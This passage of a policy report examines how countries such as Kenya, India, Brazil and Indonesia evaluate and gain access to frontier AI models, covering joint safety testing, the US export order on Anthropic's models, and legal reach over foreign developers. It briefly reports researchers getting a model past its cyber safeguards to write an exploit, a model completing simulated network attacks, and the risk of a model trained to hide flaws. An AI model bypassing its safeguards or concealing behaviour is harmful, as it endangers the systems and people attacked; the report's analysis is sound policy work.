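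Part of the explanation is that the smaller scorer supported only English, according to its developer. The agents' behaviour also mattered. On leaks in Kiswahili, both scorers disagreed with the reviewers about 35 per cent of the time for the larger agent and 53 per cent for the smaller one, which often asked for more information instead of refusing or complying. Human reviewers also differed over cases like this. But in most languages the scorers erred mainly by being more lenient than people, and they treated one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A government that relied on these scorers would probably conclude that its agents were safer than they were.

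The hacking part produced advice that could save a new institute money. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Ten attempts at each exercise gave little more certainty than five. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly raised its success rate.

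Checking the tests themselves was more important. In one of the two sets, testers found signs of a faulty test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one exercise named the wrong file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now more out of date than the lessons about method.

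### Who designs a test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues asked who could have repeated these exercises without help. They separate two kinds of control, design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests, how it scores the answers and what counts as harm. For example, the institutes had to decide whether an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without anonymising them has leaked sensitive information, which determines whether the agent passes. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access needed to run a test.

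An institute can have either kind of authority without the other, which gives four possible arrangements.

| Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Name of the arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used a foundation's grant |
| The evaluator | Someone else | Dependent innovation | Uhura, which used OpenAI's free credits |
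| Mostly someone else | Someone else | Extractive collaboration | Kenya in both 2025 exercises |
| Someone else | The evaluator | Execution without design | The EU's AI Office in July 2025 |

The framework then considers the terms of access, whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and how independent the evaluator is as a result. An institute's authority over test design also varies, from setting the rules to only contributing tasks to a test whose rules someone else has set.

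Adan and colleagues classified four of the twelve African projects they studied as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Only Sunbird and the South African university team reached a high level of independence. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Adan and colleagues define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat a test, so, as they acknowledge, a team without infrastructure was bound to score lower. They also seem to apply one of their rules unevenly. They treat an evaluator that uses a provider's free credits as having partial control over infrastructure, and they gave that rating to Lelapa AI in South Africa, which used Microsoft's credits. But they rated Uhura and two other African language benchmarks, AfroBench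 and IrokoBench, as having no control, even though these also relied on credits.

The different ratings may be justified, because Lelapa ran its own model on Microsoft's computers, while Uhura tested models that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled. But the stated rule doesn't make that distinction. If all three benchmarks had received the same rating as Lelapa, they would have moved into constrained independence, leaving only two projects in dependent innovation, neither of which ran a model. The difference between controlling a test and controlling what it runs on is still useful, but the number of projects in each group depends a lot on judgement.

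"Extractive" is also a loaded word for some of these cases. It fits the Spanish ultrasound study fairly well. Kenya's work gets the same label, even though its team wrote tasks, interpreted results and shared authorship of the July report.

The records of the joint exercises offer a better comparison because they include rich countries. The ten institutes have 29 records across the three exercises, because the United States missed the third. Seven of those records document no role, since the pilot report named only the exercise's leaders. Institutes ran models in 13 of the other 22. Singapore and Britain ran them in all three exercises, Australia in both of the 2025 exercises, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office in one each. Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs.

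### Kenya's changing role

In February 2025, Kenya's team judged the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. Singapore had run the models, written the guide for reviewers and built the tool that calculated the results. Kenya's findings, such as answers that gave a warning and then partial instructions for a crime, fitted into categories of harm that the institutes had discussed together but Singapore had put into practice.

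By July the Kenyan team had written ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. The Kenyan tasks mentioned M-Pesa, the mobile-money service most Kenyans use. When Singapore's team translated them into Hindi, it replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money so that they would make sense to Indians. Joint testing allowed Kenya to include a risk familiar to its own people in a test in nine languages, which it would have struggled to arrange alone.

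Ten tasks are too few to measure how well an agent resists mobile-money fraud. If an agent passed four, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points. Singapore also ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four non-leading institutes contributed substantially to the design in July, and only Kenya's didn't also run models.

Adan and colleagues see this as a gap in control that more money on the same terms would not close. Canada is the main evidence that the gap is not just a problem for poor countries. It handled translation, review and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the hacking results. Like Kenya, it has no recorded model runs, though it could easily have paid for some. Both countries may have chosen to specialise in languages, but the published reports don't show whether they did. A report written mainly by the leaders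 may also leave out work that others did. Adan and colleagues concede these points and plan to interview participants.

Kenya also had more freedom to repeat the February test than their account suggests. They found no record that it had a right to do so, but it hardly needed one, because both models were open-weight and Singapore had published the prompts and the testing software. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, fits on a single high-end processor that rents for a few dollars an hour. Kenya probably lacked staff time and some computing power for that exercise, both of which money can buy.

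The argument about control is stronger for the July exercise. The larger agent was a closed model, so Kenya would have depended on the developer for any further testing. Money would also not have let Kenya decide which risks the exercise covered or how it was scored. The Kenyan team could suggest, for example, that a request for a customer's M-Pesa PIN should weigh more than a plagiarised essay, but it did not make the decision.

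### Ways to give members more control

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get computing power and model access directly, and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build. Their other main recommendation is to fund institutions for several years rather than project by project.

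Members with direct access have already produced results. In July 2025 South Korea ran one of the agents at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger versions of a model usually behaved more safely than smaller ones, with one exception it could not explain. France tried a simpler set of instructions for the automated scorer. The findings are modest, but a team learns to run its own tests by doing this kind of work. The leaders could give Kenya the same opportunity at little cost by providing an account for the models and a budget for using them. But if the account closed when the exercise ended, Kenya would still be unable to test the next model.

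Leading part of an exercise would change more, but it is harder. Besides the three members that ran the pilot, only Japan has shared the lead, in February 2025, when it also ran its own tests. No lower-income member has led any part of an exercise so far. Leaders have to write instructions for reviewers in every language, build the scoring tools and deal with mistakes. Singapore had twelve credited authors in each of the 2025 exercises, while Kenya had four. A team of four could probably lead on a narrow subject that it knows better than the other members do, such as mobile-money fraud, if Singapore lent it the platform.

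Several years of funding would help Kenya keep the staff that such work requires. None of the twelve African projects combined dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a long mandate. With a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, Sunbird ran a speech-recognition study, kept control of its design and released the models. Adan and colleagues count a grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder can't withdraw it at will. That seems generous, since a funder can decline to renew it. A line in the national budget would be safer, although governments cut those too.

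Countries could share the cost of testing through a regional institute. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and people also use it in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, so one good set of Kiswahili tests could serve all six countries. The African institute that Segun and colleagues want was still only a proposal in 2025, as was a regional task force under the African AI Council. None of the twelve African projects came from such a body.

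Indonesia's nearest equivalent is the AI safety network of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The network is not listed as a participant in any of the three exercises. Singapore, a member of the association, took part as a national institute. A test in Indonesian would be a natural first project, because the 2025 exercises did not include the language. The closest language they tested was Malay, and the models sometimes slipped from it into similar languages. But a regional body could recreate the division of work that Adan and colleagues criticise. If Singapore owned the computers and wrote the scoring rules, Indonesia might spend its time checking translations.

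Countries outside the network have had tests in their languages only when a member happened to choose them. Singapore's team tested Hindi in July 2025 without an Indian institute, so India got results it had not paid for, but nobody tested Portuguese in either of the 2025 exercises. Even if Brazil doesn't join the network, a Brazilian university could translate the 699 prompts from February, run them on any open-weight model with Singapore's software and publish the results, naming the model.

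## Dependence on American and British decisions about access

The most capable models of 2026 were closed, unlike those the network tested in February 2025, and for parts of the year no foreign government could count on access to them. Access depends on the developer, which chooses its customers, and on the US government, which can forbid the developer to serve foreign governments. Most foreign governments also depend on Britain's AI Security Institute for independent findings about models they cannot test themselves.

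A large market such as India can bargain with a company because the company wants customers. But a foreign government that restricts access on security grounds may not care about lost sales. If so, the country's only options are diplomacy or a substitute model. A country that relies on the British institute's findings loses no service when the institute loses access to a model, but it may learn about a danger late or never.

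### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. About 50 received it at first through Project Glasswing, a programme in which partners find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers get a similar model. Most of these partners seem to have been American. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in mid-April that British financial institutions would soon join. A month later, however, Chaudhuri (2026) wrote in *Securing Access to Frontier AI* that the AI Security Institute was still the only body outside the United States with access. Chaudhuri also mentions reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from expanding access, so the company probably never had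 sole control over who could use the model.

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that by May, European governments wanted the model for their own security testing. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* cites a Financial Times list that includes Samsung, SK Telecom and SK Hynix from South Korea, the payment-messaging network Swift, the settlement company Euroclear, NATO, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Canada's government also got access in early June.

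Free Press Journal also counts India among the new countries. It is doubtful that the Indian government was included, because its officials were still asking to join a month later, but an Indian company may have been among the unnamed partners.

Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Kenya has fewer people than that, so an attack on a payment system or health service that only Kenyans use could not affect that many, although Anthropic did not require every partner to reach the figure. Nobody in the programme will search code that runs only in Nairobi, but Kenya still gains when a partner repairs software used worldwide. The first 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks.

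### What the British institute found

The British institute published enough about the model to help governments that could not test it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

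*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. But the new version also completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts.

The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. Such networks are probably more common in the ministries and hospitals of poor countries than in Britain's, so the finding may matter more to Kenya than to Britain, which paid for it. Like Australia's agencies, the institute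 advises organisations to take basic precautions such as installing updates and controlling who can log in.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

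Three days after the release, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

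On 26 June Lutnick waived the licence for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters source cited in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The waiver also covered their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An Indian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again while the Indian government could not. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

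| Who | What they lost on 12 June | Position on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers | Fable 5 | Restored worldwide |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5, if they had received it | Not restored |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Restored |
| American customers and partners | Both models, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners | Fable 5 restored, Mythos 5 only for approved organisations |

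Foreign partners presumably kept the older Mythos Preview, since the order did not name it. For most users abroad, the immediate loss was small. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few hospitals or ministries can have depended on it, and those that did could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Products that automatically adopt a developer's latest model were more exposed, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned. A government can protect its own services fairly cheaply by requiring each one to name a backup model and test it in advance.

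Sources disagree about why access to Mythos 5 remains limited. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) attributes the limit to export restrictions that Washington kept. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Spencer Fane state that the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic says only that it is coordinating with the government to restore access for its international partners. If no order was in force, an understanding between the company and the government was keeping foreign partners out, and they had nothing to challenge in court. In June, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

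Anthropic also tested whether the Amazon technique revealed capabilities unique to Fable 5. It reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could write the same exploit. This evidence is not neutral, because Anthropic was defending its own product. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners help that they could have got by downloading a Chinese model.

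### Whether using a model abroad is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers he relied on. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to every foreigner, including civilians in countries such as Canada and Indonesia.

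Lawyers doubted that sending a question to Fable 5 from abroad counts as an export, because the user receives an answer but never the model's parameters. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

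Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival could distil the model from its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the running version inside the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive but not decisive, because distillation is a routine way to train models and could be much easier than reconstructing source code.

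An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably leaves the legal question open. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one. A weak legal basis was little help to users abroad, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite disagreeing with it, and a court would have needed much longer to overturn it.

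### India's response

India asked for access while preparing to manage without it. After the April announcement, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the challenge "unprecedented", and the government opened talks with Anthropic. By early July it was still seeking a place in Project Glasswing. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, told a cybersecurity conference that India could not wait. The ministry had begun testing critical code with other frontier models, which he described as "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". He also encouraged government departments to set aside at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets for cybersecurity.

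Krishnan did not say how he measured 60 to 70 per cent, and the figure can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73 per cent as many steps as Mythos Preview in the British simulation but never finished the attack. The ministry's tests are still well worth doing, because fixing a single flaw can stop an attacker. However, the flaws that only a stronger model can find will remain.

The government also sped up work on Indian frontier models under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. Gupta does not say who will build them. Sarvam and BharatGen are the obvious candidates, but a model trained for Indian languages is not necessarily good at finding flaws in code. Officials presented domestic models as a way to stop depending on foreign approval, and said talks with Anthropic and Washington would continue.

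Some Indian companies responded by considering open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can run on computers in India. By industry estimates, India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and a bank that has retested and recertified its systems on another model will not quickly switch back. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to restore Indian access, but it could not make that decision alone.

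India's reaction is much better documented than those of Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Gupta and Chaudhuri record no official response from the other three governments, but they were writing about India, so this is only weak evidence that there was none. The order of 12 June applied in the same way to citizens of all four countries.

### The proposal for a trusted corridor

In May, before the export order, Chaudhuri, a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States. The two governments and the developers would agree in advance what assurances an Indian ministry or company must give before it can use the most capable models. Chaudhuri expects Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and several European countries to get access first, because American allies already have procedures for handling controlled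 technology. India is not a treaty ally and has had to work hard for American permission to import jet engines and drones. It succeeded only when the White House pushed the bureaucracy.

The argument to Washington is commercial and strategic. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion in India in eight months, and widespread use of American models makes Indians less likely to use Chinese ones. Chaudhuri warns that if American companies sold India only their second-best models, New Delhi could make it harder for them to operate there. In Gupta's report, after the June order, Nikhil Narendran of the Indian law firm Trilegal similarly proposed that India ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least for published rules on who counts as a trusted partner.

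The events of June weaken the case for the corridor, because the order barred Canada's and Britain's citizens along with everyone else's, even though both countries are among America's closest partners. A corridor might have helped India two weeks later, when Lutnick drew up his list of approved organisations. With agreed security procedures and a named contact in Washington, India would have had a better claim to join the list, though the organisations on that first list were American.

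Chaudhuri does not say what India would promise in return. The United States would probably want India to keep the models away from Chinese users and watch for distillation, and it might ask for limits on Chinese technology in the same systems. Indian companies that already use GLM or Qwen might not think access is worth those limits.

### The request to let American agencies test first

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release in June. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared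 models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports two occasions within a month when the company did not submit a model. The institute had no legal remedy, because developers give it access voluntarily.

The White House soon reversed its decision, and developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a Telegraph report of 11 October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. A country that relies on British findings therefore also relies on Britain's influence in Washington.

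Testing in sequence would delay the findings even if everyone cooperated. Suppose the American and British reviews take four weeks each and the developer releases the model as soon as the Americans finish. The British results would be ready on the day of release if the two teams worked at the same time, but four weeks later if the British had to wait for the Americans to finish.

A delay of that length is tolerable. The institute estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). At that rate they grow by about 15 per cent in four weeks, so a late report would still describe the danger fairly well. A cancelled evaluation would do more harm, because other governments would have only the developer's account and whatever the US government chose to publish.

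The American government has published little. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government finished its "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models in August but kept the text secret. CAISI, the American institute, tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, but the public learned its verdict, "extraordinarily strong", from Anthropic. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If those reports go only to American officials, foreign victims will depend on those officials to tell them about the incidents.

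### Whether to rely on foreign findings

Governments can reasonably rely on the British institute for questions whose answers are the same in every country, such as whether Mythos Preview can take over a simulated network. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute has run the same hacking tests since 2023, which lets it compare new models with old ones. A new institute could buy the computing power, but it would lack those three years of results.

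Kenya could afford the running costs of the simulated attack. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts used up to a billion. That would cost about $30,000 even at $30 per million tokens, ten times the input price of a mid-range model. The expensive part is employing people who can build a realistic network and judge what the model did in it. Kenya also could not have bought access to Mythos Preview at any price.

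The first problem with relying on the British institute is that its testers have little reason to cover local languages and systems. The events of September add a second problem, which money cannot solve. The institute needs American companies to let it test models before release, and so do the Japanese, French and Canadian institutes. Reading all four offers a government much less protection than their number suggests, because they depend on the same companies for access to the same models, and Washington could ask those companies to exclude all of them at once.

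Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya can still rely on the British institute's findings about what frontier models can do, as long as it can test them, and reserve their own staff for local tests. But they should treat a sudden gap in British reports as a warning. If the institute normally tests a developer's models but has published nothing about the latest one, a ministry can ask the British government why.

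### Agreements, domestic models and Chinese open weights

An access agreement would be most valuable for closed frontier models, because nothing else provides them. To be more than a promise, it would have to address what went wrong in June. It could require notice before a cut-off, a written reason, and a period in which hospitals and power companies keep the service while they change models. The US government would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and would probably have called the Amazon report an emergency.

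Governments may find it easier to get information about frontier models than access to them. In June Anthropic promised the US government that it would quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and would share its reports on how attackers use its models before publishing them. India or Brazil could ask the company for the same warnings without receiving a restricted model. A warning two weeks before publication could give a central bank time to act.

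Domestic models can keep a tax office or a clinic running when a foreign service stops, and their developers are subject to local law. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, which sells an alternative to American models, called the June order a "massive wake-up call". But a domestic model cannot show what Mythos could do to India's power grid unless it is about as capable as Mythos. Chaudhuri wants India to have its own models but accepts that for now the country has little choice but to rely on American ones.

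Chinese open-weight models are the only alternative that any of the four countries can adopt immediately. Once a ministry has downloaded the weights, neither Beijing nor Washington can switch the model off. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American review framework excludes open models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the American restrictions may help Chinese developers win customers abroad, and Indian companies' interest in GLM and Qwen is early evidence of this.

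India has a particular reason to hesitate over Chinese models, because it shares a long, disputed and heavily armed border with China. Chaudhuri calls it "bordering on reckless" to let closed Chinese models search Indian systems for flaws. Opinion on open-weight Chinese models is more divided. Indian engineers say they can make them safe, while strategists distrust anything from China. Running a model on computers in India keeps the data in the country, but the model could still have been trained to behave in hidden ways, such as overlooking a certain kind of flaw. The ministry could reduce that risk by having an American or Indian model check the same code. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant quoted by Gupta, warns that the US government might see widespread use of Chinese models as a political signal.

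Brazil and Kenya have no border with China, so the security objection is weaker there, and for Kenya the low cost matters more. Both would still depend on Chinese companies to release new versions, because an old copy keeps working but falls further behind attackers every month.

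## What national law can reach when the developer is abroad

The US government and the developers decide who gets the most restricted models, but developers sell most of their other models almost everywhere. Each country's law applies to what people buy and use there. Brazil, for example, can punish someone who publishes a fake video of a candidate, whichever model produced it. It has much less power over how a company in San Francisco trained that model, because the company may have no office, staff or bank account there.

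### Rules on the model, the product and its use

A government can write rules for a model, for a product built on the model, or for what people do with the product.

| Rule on | Example | Who must obey | Is that party in the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Test whether it can help with cyberattacks before release | The developer | Rarely |
| The product | Stop an image generator from undressing real people | The company that offers the product | Sometimes |
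| The use | Do not publish fake videos of candidates | Campaigns, banks, courts and other users | Usually |

A company can be in two rows. Elon Musk's xAI trains the Grok models and also offers the Grok chatbot, so a rule about chatbots gives a government some control over a developer, but only over what the chatbot does.

Many laws leave it unclear whether they regulate models or systems. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a sub-class of it. Half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the European sense, meaning a model plus the parts that make it usable. Others mix the two or refer only to "AI" or "technology". When a law is unclear on this point, a developer can argue that the duty falls on its customers.

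Vague wording can also put the burden on the wrong company. In the EU, a firm that changes someone else's model enough takes over some or all of the original developer's duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the threshold is a modification that uses roughly a third of the computation that went into the original model, far more than most adaptations need. A Kenyan law without such a threshold might treat Jacaranda Health as the developer of its adapted Llama simply because Jacaranda is in Kenya and Meta is not.

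### From a notice to a ban

Suppose a Kenyan regulator orders a Californian developer to hand over the results of its cyberattack tests. The developer has paying customers in Kenya but no office there.

The regulator first has to deliver an order to someone who must accept it. An email to a support address may go unread, as OpenAI's message to Services Australia nearly did. The EU and South Korea address this by requiring many foreign developers to appoint a local representative. Indonesia requires foreign online services to register, and in July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam until they complied. A representative gives the regulator an address and someone to question, but the developer may still have no money in the country that the regulator can seize.

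The developer might then send its public system card, call the rest confidential, or deny that Kenyan law applies. A Kenyan court could rule against it in its absence and impose a fine. Collecting the fine is harder, because American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The regulator could try to intercept what Kenyan customers owe the developer, but customers who pay by monthly subscription would never owe much at one time.

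Kenya can block the chatbot without the developer's cooperation by ordering telecoms companies to cut off its website and asking Apple and Google to remove the app. Some people would get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Cutting off the programming interface is a bigger problem, because it would also break the products that Kenyan hospitals and banks have built on the model. Many of these products may reach the model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, which any government would be reluctant to block. Blocking can't stop people from using an open-weight model once they have copies.

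Governments can apply more precise pressure through the companies that deploy a model. Kenya's central bank, for example, could tell banks to use only models whose developers have handed over their test results. The banks would probably obey, because they need their licences, and write the demand into their contracts with the developer. In February 2026, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI that is not formally binding, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that it works like binding law because a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. However, a small bank lacks the bargaining power to force OpenAI to disclose anything and may have to settle for a worse model.

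A government can also refuse to buy AI systems that don't meet its requirements. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government. This approach doesn't depend on a foreign court or on the developer having a local office, but it works only if developers want the government's business enough to comply.

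A developer that cares only about money will comply if

cost of complying < (chance of collecting the fine × fine) + profit lost through a block

If a country threatens a foreign developer with a $5 million fine that it has a 10 per cent chance of collecting, and a three-month block that would cost the developer $1 million in profit, the developer's expected loss is $1.5 million. To avoid that loss, it would hand over a report that costs $100,000 to prepare, but it would not spend $20 million retraining its model. Fourteen countries of that size could together threaten a loss of $21 million, which is enough to justify retraining if they all ask for the same change. If each asks for a different change, the developer's costs rise with every country. These figures are only illustrative, and real companies also care about their reputation, the precedent and the US government's view. Still, the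 example suggests that a small state acting alone should ask only for changes that are cheap to make, and join with other states when it wants expensive ones.

### Indonesia's block of Grok

Indonesia blocked the Grok chatbot in January 2026 because users of the social network X were making fake pornographic images of real people without their consent. Nangoy (2026), in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, reported the block on 10 January. Malaysia had also blocked Grok by 12 January, according to Nusca (2026), in *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok*.

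On 1 February Indonesia's communications ministry announced that it would restore access to Grok. The suspension had lasted three weeks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X Corp, the company behind the social network, had sent the minister a written commitment. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) summarises it as covering stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and an incident-response procedure. Alexander Sabar, the official who oversees online services, called the restoration conditional and said the ministry could review it at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*.

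It's hard to know how much of this Indonesia achieved by itself, because other governments were also acting. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general did the same on 14 January. X announced new restrictions on images of real people that day, more than two weeks before Indonesia lifted the block. But the block got Indonesia a written promise and a condition it could use again.

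X Corp could take every step on that list without retraining the model. In its January announcement, it also said it would stop users from generating certain images where they were illegal, so a company can make the same product behave differently in different jurisdictions. Indonesia changed what Grok would do for Indonesians, but there is no sign that it changed how xAI develops models.

### Brazil's suspension of X

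Brazil's 2024 dispute with X was about political speech, not AI, but it went through most of the steps from notice to ban. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered X to block accounts that he said spread disinformation and attacked democracy. X refused. On 17 August it announced it was closing its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened its representative with arrest. On 28 August he gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative, and two days later he ordered telecoms companies to block X. Anyone who used a VPN to reach it faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day.

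The court could still enforce its orders against X after the office closed, because Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of another Musk company. In September the court took 18.35 million reais from the two companies' accounts to cover fines. X then complied. It blocked the user accounts at issue, appointed a representative and paid the rest of the roughly 28.6 million reais in fines. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

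Few states could repeat what Brazil did to X against a frontier developer. X had roughly 20 million users to lose in Brazil. Starlink had money there, but the two companies had different shareholders, so using Starlink's accounts to pay X's fines was legally contentious. OpenAI and Anthropic may have no sister company with assets in the country imposing the fine. People who lost X could open an account on a rival network in minutes, whereas a hospital that lost the model behind its software would need to test another before switching.

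The demand was also easy for X to meet, because it could hide the accounts from Brazilians and leave them visible to everyone else. In both cases, the government won a change that the company could limit to one country. Neither case shows that a state can make a developer train or test a model differently.

### What the EU and South Korea require

Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the European Union and South Korea have put such demands on the developer into binding, economy-wide law.

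| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Presumed above 10^25 training operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations, and also state of the art and capable of severe harm |
| Main duties | Test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Assess and manage the model's risks |
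| Who must comply | The model's developer | AI businesses, including developers and deployers |
| Largest fine | 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, or about $20,000 |

The EU can impose much larger fines than Korea. A developer with a turnover of 30 billion euros could owe the EU up to 900 million euros, and the EU can collect because the largest American developers have European subsidiaries. Korea's maximum fine would be negligible for such a company, and the government said it would not impose fines in the law's first year, which began in January 2026. Korea's law also covers a narrower class of models, since a model must meet all three conditions.

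The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model, as The EU AI Act Newsletter explains. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

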